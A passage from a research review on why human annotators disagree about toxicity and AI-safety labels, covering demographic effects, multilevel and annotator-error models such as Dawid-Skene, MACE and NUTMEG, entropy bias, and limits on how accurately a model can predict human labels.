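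Homan and colleagues preferred a model that also included combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender. In that model, race alone had no clear effect for most groups, but East Asian women were unusually unlikely to call a reply unsafe. Because the model includes combinations, its figure for race alone describes only a reference group within each race, such as men rating the first batch of conversations. The results therefore don't show that race matters only in combination with gender.

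Differences between groups also depended on the content of the conversation. Indigenous raters had an estimated 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe when experts had judged it benign, and a 53% chance when experts had judged it extremely harmful. For white raters, the chance rose by only 11 percentage points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, so a few individuals could strongly influence the estimate. The effect of age also varied between conversations. Younger raters were generally more likely to choose "unsafe", but for the lynching conversation, 55% of Generation Z raters did so, compared with 67% of those in Generation X or older.

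Raters differed almost as much after Homan and colleagues accounted for all these characteristics. In a model without demographics, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.3 times the average odds of giving a less safe rating. In the model with demographics and their combinations, the figure was about 2.2. The comparison is rough because 44 of the 252 raters hadn't reported their race, but it suggests that most of the differences between raters were within demographic groups.

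### Insiders and outsiders

Members of a group may judge posts about that group differently from other people. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ModelCitizens* with 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Asian people, Black people, Muslims and women. They made another 4,302 versions by adding machine-written replies and earlier comments. Three members of the group (insiders) and three other people (outsiders) rated each post's toxicity to that group from 1 to 5.

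Insiders and outsiders labeled 27.5% of posts differently. This is weak evidence of a group difference, because with only three people on each side, chance alone could produce it. If, for every post, a quarter of insiders and a quarter of outsiders would call it toxic, and each side's label is the majority of its three votes, the two labels would differ on about 26% of posts even though the groups had the same views.

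The direction of the differences depended on which group a post was about. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. For posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, outsiders overestimated and underestimated the insiders' ratings about equally often. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to prejudice against certain groups and therefore overestimate how much members of those groups would mind a post.

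Goyal and colleagues had found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate content attacking their own group as more toxic. This result and the one from *ModelCitizens* can both be right, because the two studies used different texts and asked different questions. An outsider may find a post about gay people fairly harmless and still expect gay people to be hurt by it. *ModelCitizens* asked whether a post would hurt the group it was about, so its annotators were partly predicting other people's reactions.

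Extra context narrowed the gap between insiders and outsiders on posts about Asian and Black people but widened it on posts about the other six groups.

### Separate terms for items and annotators

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) argue in *Who and What?* that many comparisons of annotators have a statistical flaw. Each annotator rates many items, so their ratings aren't independent evidence about the group they belong to. If five members of a group rate 50 comments each, the 250 ratings still come from only five people, and one unusually strict person could make the whole group look strict.

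Their remedy is a multilevel model, which gives every item and every annotator a separate term. In simplified form, the rating that annotator *j* gives item *i* is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+u_i+v_j+\beta x_j+\gamma z_i+\delta x_j z_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the average rating, *u<sub>i</sub>* is how much higher or lower people tend to rate item *i*, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is how much higher or lower annotator *j* tends to rate everything. The variable *x<sub>j</sub>* is a characteristic of the annotator, such as age, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is a feature of the text, such as the number of hateful words. The coefficient *δ* measures their interaction, for example whether hateful words affect older people's ratings more than younger people's. The last term, *ε<sub>ij</sub>*, is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain.

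Including a term for each annotator in the model makes a large difference in POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. Pei and Jurgens, who created the dataset, had reported significant differences between groups of annotators. Maurer and colleagues reproduced these with a model that had a term for each item but not for each annotator. In that model, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.04. When Maurer and colleagues added a term for each annotator, the gap was still 0.19 points, but the standard error rose to 0.16. None of the previously significant group differences remained significant.

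A standard formula shows why the error grew so much. If each person gives *m* ratings, and the correlation between any two of their ratings is *ρ* after accounting for the items, then treating the ratings as independent makes the standard error of a group difference too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Annotators in POPQUORN rated about 50 comments each. With that many ratings per person, a modest correlation of 0.24 between ratings by the same annotator would make the true standard error about 3.6 times as large as one that treats all ratings as independent. The actual increase was roughly that large.

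The corrected result leaves open whether the groups differ. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 points, so Black raters might be slightly more lenient than the comparison group or half a point stricter. POPQUORN is too small to tell, with 262 annotators divided among several races and about ten age bands. This problem is less serious for Kumar and colleagues, who had far more participants and analysed how many comments each one called toxic, allowing for extra variation between people.

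Maurer and colleagues then fitted larger models to four datasets. The models included hundreds of possible effects, covering annotators' characteristics, textual features and combinations of the two. To avoid being misled by so many possibilities, they used a method that pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero. They counted an effect as surviving only if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

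| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Average ratings per item | Annotator characteristics that survived by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech corpus | 3,556 | 1,385 | 4.0 | None |
| D3CODE (toxicity, several countries) | 4,402 | 4,309 | 31.7 | In both halves: how much the person values protecting others from harm |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments | 97,489 | 10,958 | 4.7 | In all three samples: whether the person is happy to see the comment, and whether they think sites should remove it |

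The last row explains little, because someone who wants a site to remove a comment has nearly said that it is toxic. These answers are closer to a second label than to a fact about the person's background. Including them could also hide real group differences. If LGBTQ+ participants call more comments toxic and want more of them removed, LGBTQ+ identity will explain less in a model that already includes the answers about removal. Maurer and colleagues also used only about 16% of this dataset, in three separate samples. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' finding.

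According to Xu and Jurgens, D3CODE's creators found that offensiveness ratings were more strongly linked to annotators' moral values than to their geographic or cultural background. This fits other evidence that moral values can matter more than broad background categories.

### When the effect depends on the text

Several interactions survived even where no characteristic did by itself. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging over all conservatives and liberals would hide both differences. In D3CODE, about 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between annotators' characteristics and particular kinds of words. For example, women tended to give higher ratings to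 posts that contained slurs related to prostitution.

Such patterns are hard to explain as evenly spread random error. They also help explain why the average effects are weak, since people who share a background may differ from others only on posts about that background.

But an interaction can also arise by chance from which annotators rated which posts. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Hindu annotators gave lower ratings to posts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. When Maurer and colleagues looked at these posts, they found that an unusually large number of Hindu annotators had rated them, mostly as not hateful. They treat the interaction as a quirk of the sample rather than a finding about Hindus.

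Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's annotators in two and fitted the same model to each half to see how well the effects would hold up with new annotators. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. For example, an interaction between living in Egypt and the number of abusive words survived in one half but not the other.

This is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single interaction, but the effects that failed to recur may still be real. If every effect were real and had a 70% chance of passing the cut-off in each half, only 54% of those that passed at least once would pass in both, so missing the cut-off in one half is weak evidence against an effect. Passing in both halves is fairly strong evidence for it.

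The only effect that held in both POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus was the effect of the number of words with negative associations, which is a property of the text. The two datasets differed in their questions, posts and annotators, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains why the other effects were inconsistent.

### From group averages to individuals

Even if women rate a kind of post as more toxic on average, a particular woman may not. Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much knowing an annotator's group helps to predict their labels.

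Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 labels from 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' participants to train a model to predict each person's labels on comments left out of that person's training data. The basic version had a separate component for every annotator. A second version added a component for each group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The third shuffled people between groups at random, so that the groups no longer reflected those characteristics.

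Real groups worked no better than shuffled ones. For men, the F1 score (out of 100, averaged over toxic and non-toxic labels) was 68.0 for the basic version, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with shuffled groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was statistically significant for any of the four attributes.

Groups may still differ in their average views despite this result. The basic model had already learned from about 17 labels per person. If those labels show that someone is strict about insults, adding that person's age may not improve its predictions, even if older people are stricter on average. Orlikowski and colleagues make a similar point and note that group membership can still be useful as a starting guess.

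Knowing a person's group may not improve accuracy, even as a starting guess. In the example of the two groups in which 70% and 50% would call a comment toxic, someone who always guesses "toxic" is right 60% of the time. Someone who knows each person's group can do no better, because they will be right 70% of the time about the first group and 50% about the second, which also averages 60%. Knowing the groups would improve an estimate of each person's probability of choosing "toxic", but not the number of correct guesses.

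*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up led by Orlikowski, trained large language models to predict individual ratings from gender, age, race and education. Using these attributes did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on the individuals' own labels improved them by a fairly large margin.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about demographics in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model sends each rating through a few specialised parts of its network, chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. It did especially well on Kumar and colleagues' comments, POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and a set of doctor-patient conversations. On DICES, where demographics predicted little, a language model of the kind used in *Beyond Demographics* did better.

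The model's success isn't clear evidence that demographics caused the improvement, because the model also used the annotator's identity and had a different design from its competitors. Shuffling the groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

The two sides may also be answering different questions, because demographics could help a model predict the labels of new annotators and still add nothing for annotators whose labels it was trained on. A model has to rely more on demographics when its training data includes none of a person's labels. In Xu and colleagues' test on Kumar and colleagues' comments, only about 40% of the annotators also appeared in the training data.

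Xu and Jurgens conclude that the importance of demographics also varies widely by task, with little consistent effect on judgements of word similarity or inference. Toxicity and safety are among the tasks where one would most expect an effect, but even there it seems modest for most comments and larger for particular combinations of people and text.

### Disagreement within a group and errors across one

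Even if most disagreement is within groups, demographic comparisons can't establish that it reflects individual values, because people of the same age, race and politics also disagree when a text is ambiguous or an annotator is careless. Sandri's team did find subjectivity to be the main source when they sorted disagreements about offensive language by hand.

Two Black raters might disagree about the lynching conversation because one thinks a chatbot should challenge the user while the other is satisfied if it doesn't join in. Or one might have taken the tree for a place in a video game, or clicked the wrong button. All three cases would count as differences within a group. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and unclear items. Having the same people rate the conversations again would help identify slips,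 but DICES has one round of ratings.

A difference between groups doesn't show which group is right, or whether both are. Sap and colleagues think some raters mistake markers of African American English for obscenity. Where that happens, the higher ratings are errors because the words don't mean what those raters think they mean. But the gap between conservatives and liberals would look the same if the liberals had missed an insult.

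Suvarna and colleagues treat insiders' ratings as correct. This is reasonable for their question, because members of a group usually know better than outsiders what the group's members find hurtful. It is less reasonable if a team wants to know whether a post breaks a site's rules, which insiders can misread as easily as anyone. Insiders may also disagree with one another, and then an average of three ratings isn't the view of the whole group.

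Expert labels don't automatically resolve disagreement either. In DICES, the safety experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The experts may have spotted dangers that most raters missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard. The second explanation is quite likely, since the same in-house team writes the company's rating guidelines.

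To test whether outsiders rate a post differently from insiders because they don't know a dialect word, researchers could tell them what the word means and see whether their ratings then match the insiders' ratings.

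## Statistical models that divide disagreement among items, people and chance

Most existing datasets don't include annotators' reasons or repeat labels, but many record who labelled each item. Someone who clicks at random disagrees with other people on every kind of item, while a hard item divides people who usually agree. Statistical models use these patterns to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the items, the people and chance.

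### A hidden true label

The oldest of these models comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often doctors made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the right answers. They assumed that each item *i* has one true label, *z<sub>i</sub>*. A share *π<sub>k</sub>* of all items has the true label *k*, and annotator *j* gives such items the label *l* with probability *θ<sub>j,k,l</sub>*. If *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the label that annotator *j* gave item *i*, then

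$$P(z_i=k\mid \text{labels})\propto \pi_k\prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2.

| Annotator | Label | Chance of this label if the truth is 1 | Chance of this label if the truth is 2 |
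|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each column by the share of items in that category gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the majority's label has only an 11% chance of being right. This is partly because category 1 is rare, but the chance would still be just 34% if the categories were equally common.

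In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance. Dawid and Skene start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and calculate each annotator's error rates from it. They then use those rates to improve the guess, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without an answer key. Suppose there are two labels, three annotators make mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on both labels. If *A*<sub>12</sub> is how often the first two agree, the first annotator's accuracy *p*<sub>1</sub> satisfies

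$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If the agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the right-hand side is 0.64, so *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 or 0.1. The other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7 in the first case, and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. The second case, in which everyone is usually wrong, fits the labels equally well, so one has to assume that most people are usually right. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly note that if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the model can't tell which answers are correct.

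A model is identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the pattern in the data. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew whether Dawid and Skene's model was identifiable when they published it. Later researchers proved that it is under certain conditions.

Those proofs don't help if the model's assumptions are false. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the key assumption as independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 both judge comments by keywords, so they always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. Annotator 1 reads carefully and is right 90% of the time. Annotator 1 then agrees with each of the others on 66% of items, and the formula gives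 an accuracy of 66% for annotator 1 and 100% for the other two.

The model can also assign a very high probability to one label when people are divided. If 100 annotators are each 60% accurate on both labels, the labels are equally common, and 60 annotators choose toxic, the odds in favour of toxic are 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300 to 1. Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to choose word senses from up to 25 labels per item, and found high certainty for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This certainty is useful if every item has one right answer. But the odds in the example would be the same if the 40 dissenters had a sensible reading of their own, because the model assumes that each item has only one right answer.

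### Difficult items and careless annotators

In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator is equally likely to get any two items with the same true label wrong. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD that lets items differ in difficulty. It covers tasks with two labels. The chance that annotator *j* labels item *i* correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

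where *α<sub>j</sub>* is the annotator's ability and *β<sub>i</sub>*, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, 73% of the time if the easiness is 0.5, and barely more than half the time as it approaches zero. A person with negative ability is usually wrong, either from malice or from what Whitehill and colleagues call "a consistent misunderstanding".

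In one simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, half of 1,000 images were easy for everyone. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. There were presumably 25 bad annotators for every good one. The paper gives the opposite ratio, but a majority vote would then almost never be wrong.

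They also tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, where the task was to tell smiles of enjoyment from merely social ones. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the majority vote.

In GLAD, difficulty only moves people's accuracy towards chance. The model can't represent a trick question that most capable people get wrong, because it gives anyone with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right. Whitehill and colleagues also describe the hardest images as "very ambiguous", so a low *β<sub>i</sub>* could mean either that an item has a right answer people often miss or that it has two readings.

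Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, concentrated on carelessness. In their model, annotator *j* tries on a share *c<sub>j</sub>* of items and always gives the true label when trying. On the rest, they ignore the text and choose label *l* with probability *s<sub>j,l</sub>*:

$$P(y_{ij}=l\mid z_i=k)=c_j\,[l=k]+(1-c_j)\,s_{j,l}$$

Here [*l* = *k*] is 1 if the label is the true one and 0 otherwise. Hovy and colleagues admit that real people make mistakes even when they try, but wanted a model simple enough to fit without an answer key.

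MACE worked well on 800 inference items that 164 online workers had labelled and experts had checked. It recovered the expert label for 93% of items, compared with 90% for a majority vote. When the 10% of items with the least certain answers were left out, it recovered 95% or 96%. With the better of two fitting methods, the estimates of *c<sub>j</sub>* had a correlation of 0.91 with how often each worker matched the experts. A worker's average kappa with other people had a correlation of 0.70 with the same measure.

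Such models can therefore help detect one of the four ways to get a 60 to 40 split, in which 20 people pay attention and 80 click at random. With labels on fifty items, the 20 stand out because they keep agreeing with one another.

### Scored as careless for a valid reading

These models can be very unfair to a sensible minority of annotators. Suppose ten people label 100 sentence pairs. Sixty pairs are clear, 20 for each of the three NLI labels, and everyone labels them correctly. The other 40 resemble the pair about boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic. Seven people always assume that both sentences describe the same event, so they choose contradiction. The other three always allow for two events, so they choose neutral. The instructions don't specify which to assume, so neither group has made a mistake.

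MACE allows one true label per pair, and for the boat pairs the best fit is contradiction. The seven get a perfect score. The three must have been trying on the 40 clear pairs that they labelled entailment or contradiction, and not trying on the 40 boat pairs. The 20 clear neutral pairs don't help, because someone who picks neutral whenever they stop trying would get those right anyway. The likelihood of the three people's labels is therefore proportional, for each of them, to

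$$c^{40}(1-c)^{40}$$

which is highest when *c* is 0.5. Three careful people look as though they ignored half the items.

Dawid and Skene's model describes the same three as always right about entailment and neutral, but as mistaking contradiction for neutral two times out of three. A researcher might notice that they share this "error" and ask them about it. Even a version of GLAD with three labels couldn't describe them accurately. Their ability must be positive because they are right about every clear pair, but then they should get at least half the boat pairs "right", and they get none.

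If the team removed everyone who scored below 0.7, the neutral reading would disappear from the data and agreement would become perfect. The low scores would be fair if the guidelines had said to assume a single event and the three annotators hadn't read that line. But the labels would be the same either way, and the models use only the labels.

### One truth for each group

One way round this is to allow more than one true label. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE so that each group of annotators has its own true label for each item. An annotator who is trying gives their group's label, and one who isn't behaves as in MACE. If *g*(*j*) is the group that annotator *j* belongs to, and *T<sub>i,g(j)</sub>* is that group's true label for item *i*, then

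$$P(y_{ij}=l\mid T)=c_j\,[l=T_{i,g(j)}]+(1-c_j)\,s_{j,l}$$

NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input. Suppose the three people who chose neutral for the boat pairs were lawyers, the other seven weren't, and the dataset recorded professions. NUTMEG could then find both labels and give all ten people high scores. If the dataset recorded only age, and most people in each age group chose contradiction, the three would look careless again. This limitation is serious for toxicity data, where most disagreement is between people in the same demographic group.

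Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and was labelled by five annotators. NUTMEG's scores for annotators correlated with their true reliability at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the smaller group's labels, while the older methods got worse at this as the groups disagreed on more items. Its estimate of how often the groups disagreed was too high when they rarely did and too low when they nearly always did.

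The simulated annotators behaved almost exactly as the model assumes, which made the test easy, but small groups were still a problem. With five labels per item, a group that makes up 20% of annotators has no labels on about a third of items. In another test, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to get 92% of the group's labels right when the group made up 30% of annotators, and more than 15 when it made up 10%. The two groups in that test disagreed on a fifth of items, so copying the larger group's labels to the smaller group would have been right about 80% of the time.

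To test NUTMEG on real data, Ivey and colleagues used it to clean labels from POPQUORN, trained models on the results, and measured how well the models predicted the labels that each demographic group gave new items. NUTMEG improved predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that people's views of offence in this dataset didn't vary systematically by group. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the same comments and also found that no group difference remained significant once they accounted for individual annotators.

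Researchers can also form the groups from the labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts annotators into a chosen number of clusters by how often they agree. This would separate the seven people from the three without using anyone's profession. But it would just as readily group people who all think "contradiction" means "not stated", and treat their mistaken answers as true for that group. Xu and Jurgens note that models with hidden true labels can struggle when each item has few labels. Estimating a separate true label for each group makes this harder, because fewer labels are available for each estimate.

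### Five parts of a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, allow every annotator a truth of their own. They borrow from survey research and psychological testing, which have long treated an answer as a true value plus error. In their framework, the label that annotator *j* gives item *i* on occasion *t* depends on five things:

$$y_{ijt}\sim f(\mu_i+\delta_{ij},\ \beta_i,\ \rho_j,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

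| Part | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| *μ<sub>i</sub>*, shared truth | What people in general take the right label to be | An outside standard, or an assumption that the consensus is right |
| *δ<sub>ij</sub>*, personal deviation | This person's lasting view of this item, where it differs from the shared one | The same people labelling the same items more than once |
| *β<sub>i</sub>*, item difficulty | How hard the item is for everybody | Several annotators per item, and some way to know the truth |
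| *ρ<sub>j</sub>*, annotator tendency | This person's habits across all items, such as strictness | Many items per person, with the same items going to everyone or at least overlapping |
| *σ<sub>ijt</sub>*, momentary noise | Tiredness, distraction and slips | The same people labelling the same items more than once |

Suppose everyone rates the same items twice on a scale, and has forgotten their first answers by the second time. Different people's ratings of the same item have a correlation of 0.4. These ratings share only the item, so items account for 40% of the variance. One person's ratings of different items have a correlation of 0.1, so people's general habits account for 10%. One person's two ratings of the same item have a correlation of 0.7. Items and habits explain 0.5 of that, and the other 0.2 means that personal deviations account for 20% of the variance. The remaining 30% is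 noise.

Without the second round, researchers could only tell that personal deviations and noise add up to 50%. If each person had rated different items, researchers also couldn't tell a strict rater from one who happened to get nastier comments. Chew and colleagues therefore recommend collecting repeated labels and having the same annotators cover the same items.

Neither fully separates the shared truth from difficulty, because truth and difficulty are both properties of the item. If nearly everybody misses a coded insult every time they label it, "not toxic" looks like the shared truth. A lasting personal deviation isn't necessarily valid either. For example, colour-blind annotators who call green fruits red would show a lasting deviation on each of those fruits.

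### The framework applied to VariErr

Chew and colleagues tested this on VariErr, in which four annotators labelled 500 inference items, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. They conclude that the data fit a separate truth for each annotator better than one truth shared by all.

Their main test looks at who accepts whose labels. They model the chance that judge *k* accepts the explanation that labeller *j* wrote for item *i* as

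$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})}=a+u_i+v_j+w_k+r_{jk}$$

with separate terms for the item, the labeller, the judge, and the particular pair of labeller and judge. The more one of these terms varies, the more that source matters. The last column of the table converts the variances into acceptance rates, starting from a typical rate of about 90%.

| Source | Variance | Acceptance rate one standard deviation below and above average |
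|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.94 | 78% and 96% |
| Judges | 1.16 | 76% and 97% |
| Labellers | 0.02 | 89% and 92% |
| Labeller–judge pairs | 0.23 | 86% and 94% |

Before giving these results, Chew and colleagues say that the item variance should be much larger than the other three if there is one shared truth, and that the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance if truths are individual. VariErr fits neither prediction. Its judge variance is the largest of the four, and its labeller and pair variances add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance.

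Their conclusion depends heavily on the judges. In explaining the criterion, they say that high variance among labellers *or judges* is a sign of lasting personal differences. This is true, but the judges may differ only in leniency. A judge who says "makes sense" to nearly every explanation and one who rejects a quarter of them regardless of the label can still agree about the right label for every item.

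There were also only four judges. Even if we knew exactly how lenient each one was, the usual 95% interval for a variance based on four people would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. For the judges that is roughly 0.4 to 16, so it isn't clear that they vary more than the items do.

The pair term is closer to what the theory describes, because it would be large if some annotators regularly accepted each other's reasoning and rejected other people's. But in four of the 16 pairs, a person judges their own explanations, and people may be more lenient with their own. The model also has no term for personal deviation, which is how a particular judge sees a particular item. VariErr may have enough data to estimate one, since judges often saw two or more explanations for the same label on the same item. Accepting or rejecting them together would suggest that a judge has a settled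 view of the label.

Chew and colleagues fitted two other models to predict errors. The first counts a label as an error if it differs from the consensus, meaning the label whose explanations received the most approval. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. But they called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted explanations for more than one label. When someone chooses an unpopular label and later stands by it, the label counts as an error and also makes the item count as ambiguous. Errors and ambiguity would therefore be correlated even if ambiguity in the text had no effect. Chew and colleagues say that the ambiguity variable is only descriptive and doesn't show that ambiguity causes errors, but they also cite it as evidence that ambiguity is the main source of error in the items.

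This model also includes two "trials" per label, which are meant to capture momentary noise. But no annotator labelled an item twice; the trials are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also takes into account whether the annotator still accepted the explanation. A difference between them therefore reflects the scoring rules rather than tiredness or distraction.

The second model counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. Annotators differed a lot in how often they did this, while the items made almost no difference. Chew and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence of lasting personal tendencies, but a tendency to reject one's own explanations doesn't show that different answers are correct for different people. It could come from careless labelling in the first round or strict judging in the second.

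They call the pattern "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation, and point out that two annotators may agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. Lasting disagreement may also reflect a split between experts and novices. So even a large pair variance would not have shown that both sides were right. VariErr's simpler figures are better evidence that an item can have more than one correct label, because after the second round many items still had two or more labels that were each backed by someone who had originally chosen them.

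### Entropy from a few labels

Other researchers measure how divided people are on each item, usually with entropy, and treat the result as the item's share of the disagreement. With few labels, entropy comes out too low on average. An item with one label, for example, always has an entropy of zero. Small samples tend to be more lopsided than the population, and this lowers entropy more than the occasional overly even sample raises it.

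If an item has *K* labels that people might plausibly choose and *N* people label it, the average shortfall is approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

The formula gives the shortfall in natural units (nats), and dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts it to bits. For samples of five labels from the 60/40 comment, the shortfall is 0.14 bits. Adding it back raises the average entropy from 0.80 to 0.94 bits, close to the true 0.97. With 100 labels, the shortfall is only 0.007 bits.

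The correction works only for averages over many items. For a single item with a three-to-two split, adding 0.14 bits gives an entropy of 1.12 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two labels. The correction also depends on *K*, the number of plausible labels for an item, which is unknown. If everyone would label an item the same way, *K* is 1 and no correction is needed.

Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, because its formula is correct on average for any number of labels from two upwards.

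### How accurate could a model be?

Disagreement also limits how well a computer model can predict people's labels. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, a model that has to guess the answer of one person picked at random can be right at most 60% of the time. If *p<sub>i,k</sub>* is the share of people who would give item *i* the label *k*, the lowest possible error rate over *M* items is

$$C=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-\max_k p_{i,k}\right)$$

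A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. Two people agree about this comment only 52% of the time, and a model that always answers "toxic" is right more often than that.

Small samples also distort estimates of this limit. With three labels per item, the majority label gets an average share of 76%, so the lowest possible error rate seems to be 24% when it is really 40%.

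Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined how much this correction matters for GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Each item has an average of 3.41 annotators. The correction matters a great deal because, with three labels and five plausible emotions, the formula for entropy gives a shortfall of nearly one bit.

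Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven categories and estimated how much of a publicly available model's 38.8% error rate was unavoidable. The raw shares gave a lowest possible error rate of 25.8%. A method designed for small samples gave 39.1%, which can't be right because the model's actual error rate was slightly lower. Depending on the method, the model's estimated room for improvement was either 13 percentage points or none.

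Some of the disagreement is presumably carelessness, so Inoshita also estimated how often each annotator had ignored the text, much as MACE does. Inoshita split each item's annotators into two groups to avoid testing the limit on the labels used to calculate it. Across all the methods, estimates of the unavoidable share of the model's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Varying some other settings reduced the lowest estimate to about 34%. Inoshita therefore claims only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable, and only for this dataset.

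Allowing for carelessness also changed a comparison between tasks. Before the adjustment, people seemed to disagree more about irony than about offensiveness. Afterwards, the lowest possible error rates were 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness, so the extra disagreement about irony may have been mostly noise. But with about five labels per item, it is hard to separate the effect of removing noise from the effect of having so few labels.

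Even the conservative figure of 33% may include annotators' mistakes. Inoshita's adjustment removes only labels that have nothing to do with the text, so it leaves in mistakes prompted by the item itself. If 40% of people miss a coded insult, a model that recognises it will still fail to match a randomly chosen person 40% of the time. That error is unavoidable when predicting what people will say, even though the model's answer is correct.

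## Using language models to find errors and ambiguity

Most of the statistical models above use only the labels. A language model also processes the text, so its behaviour might help explain why people disagree about an item. Researchers have set language models three tasks: predicting how much people will disagree, reproducing the label distribution, and separating errors from valid labels.

A model can predict how much annotators disagree without predicting how many chose each label, and it can predict both without showing why they disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and 40% don't. A model that predicts 40% toxic and 60% not toxic gets the amount of disagreement right but the distribution wrong. A model that predicts 60% toxic gets both right, but its prediction doesn't show whether the other 40% missed a coded insult or just tolerate insults to politicians.

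### Labels that a model is slow to learn

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced an influential early method. Training a model usually takes several passes through the data, called epochs. After each epoch, the method records the probability that the model gives to an item's recorded label. If this probability is *p<sub>i,e</sub>* for item *i* after epoch *e*, and there are *E* epochs, the item's confidence and variability are

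$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_{i,e}\qquad\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_{i,e}-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

An item is easy to learn if the model's probability for its assigned label stays near 0.9 during training, and hard to learn if it stays near 0.1. If the probabilities over four epochs are 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, their mean, called confidence, is 0.5, and their standard deviation, called variability, is about 0.25. *Dataset Cartography* calls items with high variability "ambiguous" because the model's probability for the label changes a lot during training, but people may all read the sentence in the same way.

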